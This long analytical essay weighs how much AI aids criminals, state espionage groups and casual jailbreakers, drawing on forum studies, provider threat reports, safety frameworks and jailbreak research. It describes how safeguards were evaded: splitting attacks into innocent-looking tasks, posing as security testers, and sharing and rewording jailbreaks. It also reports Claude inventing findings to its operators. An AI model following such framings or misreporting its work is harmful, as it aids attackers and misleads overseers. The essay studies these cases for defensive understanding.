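Hughes and colleagues found traces of both by the end of 2025, and judged that even vibercrime probably overstated the disruption so far. Members hardly mentioned agents for running servers, managing networks of hijacked computers or cashing out, and nobody seemed to be selling such agents.

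The scenarios help classify later cases. The 34-hour token theft by a ShinyHunters affiliate looks like an early, partial case of the stand-alone complex. But the thief may well have been experienced, so the case doesn't show a beginner buying a gang in a box.

### A smaller study of more professional forums

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses data from a commercial threat-intelligence platform, covering 163 threads from 21 forums. The threads contain 2,264 messages posted by 1,661 people between January and July 2025. The title of Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* overstates the findings, since the article says the criminals are at an early stage of adoption.

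Much of what they found agrees with the Cambridge data. Members mostly experimented with ordinary products, and ChatGPT came up in 52.5% of the threads that mentioned a legal AI service. Fifty threads were about chatbots made for crime, but many of these chatbots just resold access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak. Members complained that AI-written code used functions that didn't exist, and they worried that AI companies were keeping their chat histories.

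But Dupont and colleagues also saw activity that barely appears in the larger study. Some sellers offered automated calling systems that ran fraudulent phone calls and passed promising victims to a human. Others advertised hourly help with setting up models. Several elite forums had opened sections for AI specialists. The two studies used different samples, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that professionals were ahead of beginners in 2025. Dupont expects scams to benefit from AI sooner than malware, because the profits are easier to reach and individuals have less AI-based protection than companies.

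### OpenAI's banned accounts

OpenAI could read what criminals typed into ChatGPT during the same period. In October 2025, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. By then the company had reported more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules, including networks used for scams, hacking and political influence campaigns.

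The longer report behind that announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a Russian-speaking criminal who was building password-stealing malware. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, so the criminal asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for simple chores. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had provided anything unavailable from public sources.

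Novelty is a demanding standard for harm. A public library contains everything in a first-year chemistry course, but most people learning chemistry still benefit from a teacher. Similarly, a model that offers only existing information could still help a beginner finish a working program that they would never have finished alone. OpenAI found no novel attacks in the cases it studied, but this is much weaker evidence about how much models help beginners.

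OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that the company named "Date Bait". The scammers very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. They used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fake dating service, where a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted to meet. The scammers then took over from the chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, with help from ChatGPT and some automation. They persuaded victims to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions" and blocked each man when he had no more money to give.

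The group was organized like a sales company, with a lead-generation department, a reception team and supervisors. It used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI relied mostly on the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify how much money they took.

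A second group, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money for a fee. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to forge credentials such as a New York bar association card.

Scammers ran both kinds of fraud long before chatbots existed. OpenAI judged that AI-written text was not decisive to the success of the operations in its February report, and that targeted advertising was a key reason men responded to Date Bait. This fits the sceptics' argument that distribution and organisation matter more than technical skill. Yet an old fraud does more damage when it reaches more people, so a gang's ability to hold fluent conversations with hundreds of people at once may make a great difference to its victims.

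OpenAI's later reports don't change this picture much. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers another Cambodian network, probably based around the city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. The company found signs that some of the people typing the messages were trafficking victims held there by debt. Such workers are low-skill offenders, but very different from a self-taught lone hacker. They don't choose their tools, and AI probably matters to them mainly because it lets their bosses hire people who don't speak the scam targets' language.

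### Who doesn't post on forums

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they couldn't observe invitation-only groups, large criminal organisations or states. States hardly matter to a claim about low-skill criminals, but organisations like the one behind Date Bait matter more because they employ many people with little technical skill. The researchers acknowledge that their data offers little insight into AI-assisted corporate and consumer fraud, which they suspect happens in more professional operations. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the FBI logged over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. These figures don't show who committed the frauds or how many would have happened without AI, but they make it hard to treat forum discussions as a guide to all low-skill crime.

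Criminals who use AI successfully may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that anyone with a reliable method could earn money and admiration by selling it, and that earlier innovations soon produced guides, add-ons and paid support. They looked for a similar market around AI and mostly didn't find one. That is reasonable evidence that few criminals have reliable AI methods to sell, but weaker evidence about how many sell products made with AI. The British ransomware seller whom Anthropic described was advertising on criminal forums during the period of the study. Buyers can't easily tell that a model wrote a ransomware kit, and a seller who can't code has good reason not to mention it.

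The researchers' data contains another example of why a drop in discussion is hard to interpret, since it could reflect either success or disappointment. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and they think this may be because the methods worked and people no longer needed to talk about them. Discussion of Dark AI also declined, and they take that as a sign of disappointment. Both readings are believable because members had reported successes with the articles but had complained about Dark AI from the start.

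The most serious limitation is that the data ends a month before the FortiGate campaign began, and most of the known attacks in which agents did much of the work came later still. Hughes and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that a major innovation might emerge in 2026.

The evidence since then is mixed. In November 2026, Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, said that reliance on AI had led attackers to make many mistakes, with little sign of greater sophistication (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). The same month, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study that found criminals using autonomous agents to run attack campaigns. These findings can both be true because agents can make many mistakes while running a campaign.

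Forum members' worries about AI have also changed. In the Cambridge data, they worried about losing their legitimate programming jobs to it. By June 2026 they also feared losing criminal work to it, according to Sophos research described by Palmer (2026) in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, which suggests that they consider AI useful.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that forum members could easily buy access to AI models, but many didn't know what to do with it and asked each other for help with basic setup. That supports the sceptics' account of beginners. However, members also helped each other with practical criminal techniques, and new channels devoted to AI kept appearing. This begins to resemble the exchange of guides and methods that Hughes and colleagues had expected if AI was making a real difference.

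TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that around the start of December, hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they were too busy to collect the ransoms. If that is accurate, collecting money has become the bottleneck, as the sceptics' theory would predict. But it has become one only because AI has greatly increased the number of attacks, which contradicts their view that AI has changed little.

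### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Hughes and colleagues distrust much of the evidence against this view because of who publishes it. Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when a few criminals' experiments look like a major trend. AI companies benefit when people believe their models are powerful, even dangerously so. Both usually keep the underlying data private, so outsiders can't check how typical their cases are.

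This is a good reason to discount general statements about an AI crime wave. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, cited Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon on a surge in criminal AI tools. More advertisements for such tools needn't mean more crime, particularly when earlier products disappointed their customers. The objection has less force against a specific, documented attack. AWS described the FortiGate operator as rather bad at hacking, which a company trying to exaggerate a threat wouldn't normally do.

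OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting that ChatGPT gave criminals nothing new. Security companies, however, sometimes publish findings that go against their commercial interest, and those findings deserve extra weight. Larson's remarks are one example. Another is Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, an earlier review that found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on a prominent Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency.

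The academics have no product to sell, but they have a strong opinion. They dismiss scenarios in which AI takes over critical systems as effectively science fiction, and their main advice to industry and police is "don't panic". Their advantage is that other academics can access CrimeBB and check their interpretation of it.

### How data from 2026 could decide the matter

The simplest way to test the sceptical view is to repeat the forum study on threads from 2026. Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains for beginners would lead to a visible trade in tools, guides and services. If the new threads show beginners selling each other agent set-ups, and buyers with no background report that these work, the sceptical view will be wrong about the present even if it was right about 2025. More complaints about broken code would support the sceptical view.

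Dupont proposes tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. This would be easy to measure, and sellers have little reason to hide a fashionable feature, although he accepts that advertising isn't the same as adoption. Customer reviews and repeat purchases would be better evidence that the products work.

Researchers could also follow individuals who joined a forum in 2019, 2022 and 2026 and measure how long each took to get from a first basic question to a first credible sale or successful attack. If the 2026 group took a third of the time, AI would be the most likely explanation, provided the forum's membership and the available ready-made tools hadn't changed too much. If the 2026 group learned to code faster but took just as long to make money, Hughes and colleagues would be right about where the obstacle lies.

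None of this would detect people who learn from a chatbot and never join a forum. To find them, researchers would again need interviews with offenders or evidence from police. The worst result for the sceptics would be a large number of capable offenders with no forum history, because it would mean that the beginners who gained most from AI were missing from the forum posts researchers had studied.

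## The view that the most damaging attackers should set the standard

Some people think providers should design safeguards around the attackers who could do the most harm, even if only a handful of them open an account, because a few grave attacks could do more damage than all the ordinary ones together. On this view, a provider may need safeguards that can withstand a foreign intelligence service even if most low-skill criminals gain little from AI.

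The argument for this view has four premises. First, a small number of attackers cause, or could cause, most of the harm. Second, these attackers change their methods when something blocks them, so a safeguard that recognises only known tricks won't stop them for long. Third, a safeguard good enough to stop them will also stop weaker attackers, much as a sea wall built for the worst storm in a century also keeps out ordinary tides. Fourth, some of the damage would be permanent, so a provider can't wait until after a disaster to improve its safeguards.

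Government spies are the obvious candidates for the worst attackers, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two of their operations.

### A Chinese campaign that Claude mostly carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

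The group had built software that ran many copies of Claude Code at once. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

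Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen credentials and deciding what data to take. The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labour, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. On this account, Claude saved labour for people who already knew how to organise a break-in.

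Claude often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such errors may explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets.

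Murray and other outsiders also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing these privately. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done.

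Others doubted Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the account a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that AI companies exaggerate dangers to get rules that suit them.

Whatever its motives, Anthropic itself reported the fabricated results and the low success rate. It agrees with Beaumont that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, so the two disagree mainly about how much the automation matters. Easterly's question remains open, but the general claim that agents can carry out most of a break-in no longer depends on Anthropic alone, because Google's six-hour case also supports it.

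### A Russian operation that rebuilt its own tools

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the second operation, GTG-20006. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to a group called Midnight Blizzard. The US government has tied that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

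Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was especially interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking that software apart and obtained the system's parts list, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

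The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used that access to go after particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. In North Africa, it broke into a government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

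The group used AI at every stage, but its most unusual use was in avoiding detection. Security companies usually slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, because the spies then need time and skilled programmers to write something new. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for security products detecting its programs. When a product detected one, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the product no longer did. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the agents' written instructions.

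Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who may no longer be able to identify malware faster than attackers can change it. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt a program or how often they succeeded. The warning also applies mainly to defences that recognise a program by its code. A company that watches for suspicious behaviour, such as somebody copying an entire mailbox, could still detect a rebuilt program.

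### What other state groups did with Gemini

Most state groups seem to have got less from AI than these two. In February 2026, Google reported that groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia had used its Gemini models in the last quarter of 2025. The groups had become more productive at researching targets, writing phishing messages and developing malware, but Google had not seen any of them achieve "breakthrough capabilities".

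Much of the work was mundane. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target might respond to. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, looked up job roles and salaries in the defence industry. Two Chinese groups were more ambitious. APT31 pretended to be a security researcher and had Gemini plan tests of specific American targets. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week for research and to fix its code, although the model refused to build anything that broke Google's rules.

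Google thinks a third Chinese group, APT41, was probably behind another set of requests. Several times it gave Gemini the introductory pages for free software tools and asked for explanations and examples. A provider that saw only those questions would probably think they came from a beginner.

These findings cover one company's models, and only up to the end of 2025. GTG-20006 was active later, while models were improving quickly. The February report is therefore better evidence that state groups started with routine uses than that they still limit themselves to those uses.

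### Whether a few attackers cause most of the harm

No provider has published figures that would let outsiders rank attackers by the harm they caused, and the available evidence is mixed. GTG-20006 alone obtained identity records on 300,000 people, and its theft of drone designs could lead to deaths in a war. But the FBI recorded at least $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, an average of roughly $40,000 per complaint. That large total is made up of ordinary losses, although a few big gangs may be responsible for much of it.

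We can learn little from past losses about disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and preventing it deserves a great deal of effort, but if the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death a year. Nobody could tell which probability is right by waiting to see what happens, so people can look at the same records and reach opposite conclusions.

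A more basic objection is that blocking the attackers who do the most harm may not prevent the most harm. A hypothetical fraud gang might do $10 million of damage a year with a model and half that without one, while a spy agency might do $100 million with a model and only 2% less without one. Blocking the gang would then prevent $5 million of harm a year, and blocking the agency would prevent $2 million. States can also build their own models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that Chinese state hackers chose Claude when they had private models that no American company could monitor. She guessed that they wanted attention. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work, in which case losing access would have made them less effective.

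### Whether capable attackers adapt

GTG-20006 is the best evidence that skilled attackers adapt to defenses, because it automated its response to being detected. GTG-1002 also tailored its requests to Claude's safeguards by splitting up the work and inventing an innocent purpose for it.

But skilled groups can also be careless. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Google used security lapses by several state groups to act against them. Adapting to a provider may also be harder than adapting to antivirus software. Spies can buy an antivirus product and test their malware against it in private for as long as they like, but each failed attempt to get past a provider's monitoring leaves a record and may lose them an account.

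Attackers who aren't experts can adapt too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns of "continually adaptive attackers" in its discussion of people with only basic technical training. A beginner can adapt by copying a new jailbreak that someone else has worked out. But a skilled group can respond to a defence that nobody has beaten before, so the premise holds best for new safeguards and for attacks on a chosen target.

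### Whether a defence against experts also stops everyone else

Anthropic's policy relies on something like this premise. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends measures similar to those for known weapons, "but to a higher standard". Under that standard, even a well-funded and well-staffed team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A classifier that stops such a team from getting answers about a dangerous virus will presumably also stop a curious student who asks the same questions.

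The premise fails when weaker attackers have different goals from the most damaging ones. A biology classifier, however robust, would not have stopped the Cambodian romance scammers from translating their messages.

Monitoring has the same limitation. GTG-1002 made several requests a second at its busiest, so a provider might set an alarm for that rate. If 5,000 scammers each sent 20 polite messages a day, the provider would process 100,000 fraud-related messages a day without triggering the alarm. A threshold low enough to catch the scammers would also catch millions of ordinary customers. Providers need other evidence to detect fraud, such as links between accounts and reports from victims.

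AI companies don't apply the premise to all misuse either. Anthropic deals with catastrophic risks in its scaling policy and leaves other harms to its general usage rules. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is often a better response to influence campaigns than testing a model's abilities beforehand.

Stronger protection also costs money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. That expense may be justified for a model that can break into well-defended systems, but it is harder to justify if the same money would have paid for investigators who could close thousands of scam accounts.

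### Whether the harm can be undone

Irreversible harm gives a provider a reason to act before it has much evidence. When people misuse an image generator, the provider can study the first hundred cases and tighten its filters before there are a thousand more. It can't learn from engineered pandemics that way, because the first one could kill millions. The Decoder reported that under the 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the company would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

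Small crimes can be irreversible too. A teenager can't recall a fake nude once her classmates have copied it, and an 80-year-old who loses his savings to a romance scam is unlikely to earn them back. The damage from some state espionage can be partly repaired, since an organisation can change stolen passwords, though a drone maker can't make a rival forget its designs. Permanence alone therefore doesn't distinguish the most capable attackers from the rest. The argument for planning ahead is strongest when harm is permanent and so large that waiting to learn from the first case would be unacceptable.

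### Why the worst attacker may be a beginner

Biology is the clearest example of such harm, and the attackers developers fear there often have little training. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried more about people reproducing threats that experts already understood than about new ones (Fortune, 2025). A model's instructions might enable a beginner to make a known pathogen, but would add little for an expert who could already make it. Only controlled trials can show how much models help beginners.

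*Risky Business*, by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes two dangers that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT Agent. The product might teach beginners to make or use dangerous biological material, or help experts create, modify and deploy known threats. OpenAI found that turning such material into a weapon would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. That would give the provider many chances to notice a beginner, but an expert might need only a few answers, each of which could pass for ordinary research.

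Planning for the most damaging attacker is therefore different from planning for the most skilled one. In espionage, the most damaging attackers may also be the most skilled, but for biological weapons, someone who accepts the worst-case argument could want much the same safeguards as someone who thinks AI has made amateurs dangerous.

### How developers' thresholds name the attacker

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks set out the protections a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things, and specify the attackers the companies fear. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the threshold for people with basic technical training applies only to known biological and chemical weapons. The threshold for new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent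 PhD graduates of leading universities.

Even this team isn't made up of the world's best experts. Anthropic is concerned that a model could replace the one person the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". The current definition doesn't require a state's involvement, though a state could pay for such a team.

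The recommended security measures also depend on the attacker. For known weapons, Anthropic asks developers to guard against opportunistic theft of a model's weights. For new weapons, it asks them to guard against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't restrained by any credible international or industry rules.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model belongs in the lowest tier if it only lowers barriers for experts, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. This ranking makes sense if the main danger is that more people could make a weapon. A model reaches the top tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the engineering or production of a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

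A model reaches the middle cyber tier by removing the obstacles that keep small organisations from running larger attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The top tier isn't tied to a type of attacker. It covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. Even a person with no skill could use such a model to attack, which is one argument for restricting who can use it.

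In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, which is separate from the three-tier policy. OpenAI says a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in August, so its definitions may change.

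Google's thresholds differ by the amount of harm rather than the type of attacker. In April 2026, it added a lower set of thresholds to its framework, for "significant" rather than "severe" harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern attackers with low to medium resources. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that none of the company's models had yet reached the critical level in biology, and that Google would not launch one that reached it unless appropriate protections were in place.

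## Casual users, shared jailbreaks and misuse that needs none

The three views described so far are mostly about crime, espionage and weapons, and barely cover casual users. Few of these users could get past a good safeguard on their own, but they can copy a jailbreak from someone who could. At least one popular product has also let them do serious harm without any jailbreak.

### The people who invent jailbreaks

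The people who first broke chatbots in public mostly did it for enjoyment. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers approached the people who posted most about breaking chatbots and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

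Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One interviewee gave friends and family challenges, such as getting a model to suggest crimes. Many also worried about the technology and wanted people to see how easily its safeguards broke. Some tested models for a living or hoped to, and many mentioned the attention their work got. One had reached about 100,000 people with a version of the rap song "Baby Got Back" that ChatGPT wrote in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

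None of the interviewees admitted to wanting to hurt anyone. But Inie and colleagues concede that people would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview, and they recruited people who shared their methods openly. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about anyone who jailbreaks models quietly for worse reasons. They suggest, however, that the people who invent jailbreaks are often not the ones who use them to do harm.

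Most interviewees who weren't professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon inventing each jailbreak. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were active in the jailbreaking scene, and said they constantly adapted one another's ideas.

Ordinary people could sometimes invent jailbreaks too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. Half were novices, defined as people who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. Everyone could try as often as they liked and received a $15 gift card.

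Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Many then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those also failed. The experts mostly imitated jailbreaks they had already seen, and they got detailed answers more often than the novices did. Some novices never succeeded, but others did. The novices also tried more varied approaches than the experts, perhaps because they had fewer examples in mind. Letting people use ChatGPT to help write their jailbreaks made no statistically significant difference.

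A request for a fake news story is fairly mild, and GPT-3.5 was much easier to jailbreak than today's leading models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people could jailbreak a model without technical training in 2023 than that a beginner could do it now.

### A few inventors and many copiers

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how people shared jailbreaks during ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels.

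The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4.

This concentration is less extreme than it first appears. If none of their prompts overlapped, the 28 persistent accounts contributed about 250 jailbreaks, or 18% of the total. Hundreds of amateurs who posted once contributed more in total. But many posts were variations on someone else's idea. Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest involved an average of 24 accounts over 208 days.

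Most people who copy jailbreaks probably don't appear in these figures, because they can paste one without posting any. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts shared a jailbreak there, and nobody knows how many of the other members used the ones they read.

Copying works so well because a jailbreak is just text, and a novice who pastes an expert's jailbreak sends the model exactly what the expert sent. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the largest families on questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. For questions about illegal activity, it answered 5% without a jailbreak and all of them with the best one.

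One person's afternoon of work could therefore give thousands of people the same access. Applying the answers still took skill, so many beginners on criminal forums couldn't make use of the code they obtained.

### How much patching helps

A provider can limit the damage from a jailbreak by patching it before many people have copied it. If 500 new people copy it each day, 1,500 will have it after three days and 120,000 after 240 days. The longer period is realistic for 2023, since one of the most effective jailbreaks Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days.

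OpenAI eventually blocked most of these jailbreaks. Those from the largest families worked about as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, but their average success rate fell to 10.3% on the November version. That version refused even to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably added something that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

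That kind of patch is very effective against people who only paste jailbreaks, but less effective against people who experiment with them. Shen and colleagues found that rewording the old jailbreaks often revived them, usually in fewer than ten attempts, and the success rate of the best one rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. A few jailbreaks from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without changes, perhaps because OpenAI hadn't noticed them.

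Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their jailbreaks publicly, and the group's methods took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Secrecy makes a jailbreak last longer but keeps it from most casual users, and a provider's staff can usually find the jailbreaks that casual users find easily.

By 2025, copied jailbreaks seem to have worked much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025) monitored several online platforms for new jailbreaks and tested them on current models. Jailbreaks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Shen and colleagues used different models and tests, so comparing the two studies doesn't reliably measure the size of the fall since 2023. But a large fall fits the complaints on criminal forums that new jailbreaks quickly stopped working. Success rates this low would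 presumably put off most people who are just curious, but not someone willing to try dozens of jailbreaks.

*PrompTrend* also found that 42.9% of jailbreaks appeared on Discord before anywhere else. But in late 2023, more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection came from public websites. People may have moved to less public places as providers got faster at patching, but the difference could also be because the two projects watched different sites.

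### How long expert testers need

Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists to break leading models before criminals do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of its tests. The testers look for universal jailbreaks, among other things. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safety rules that works generally rather than for one question.

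The time testers needed to find a jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined, though some companies' models were better protected than others.

These safeguards should stop nearly all casual users from inventing a universal jailbreak, because doing so takes several hours of skilled work, far more than they would attempt. But a specialist could do it in a day. If that specialist published the result and 10,000 people copied it before the provider patched it, seven hours of work would come to about two and a half seconds per person. Testing times measure only how long it takes to invent a jailbreak. To estimate how many people would get through, a provider also needs to know how likely the inventor is to publish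 and how quickly its own staff would respond.

Paying people who invent jailbreaks to report what they find, as software companies do through bug bounties, might be an efficient way to protect a model against casual users. Interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest that many inventors would be receptive, since they wanted recognition, work or safer models. Payment would be less effective with inventors who enjoy the publicity more than the money.

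### Whether laboratory attacks are a good guide

Academics were studying how to fool AI systems long before ChatGPT. Many of their attacks use gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to search efficiently for a small change to the input that fools the model, such as one that makes a spam filter accept spam. Calculating gradients directly requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have.

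Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that gradient-based attacks are a poor guide to what attackers do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of an attack that used gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, an AI system that identifies fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had existed for decades.

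Their explanation is economic: attackers choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and that is rarely a mathematical one. The researchers illustrate this with a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, so the winners' attack was more efficient by the usual academic measure. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so a criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach. Both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

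Academic papers seldom count this kind of human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on AI systems or defences against them. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none of those figures included people's time. The researchers conclude that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

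This argument fits jailbreak communities well, since their members write in ordinary language and copy whatever works. It also fits the Chinese espionage group that got round Claude's safeguards by splitting up its requests and claiming to be testing defences. The group probably had people who could do the mathematics, but these methods didn't require any.

The evidence for the general claim is still incomplete. News reports seldom explain how an attacker produced a particular input, so an incident database could easily miss a gradient-based attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network break-ins, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its source, so it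 adds little independent support.

Others reply that attackers can benefit from a laboratory method without using it themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone with no access to the model's internals could run a similar attack by trying random changes and keeping the best ones, though this would take more attempts.

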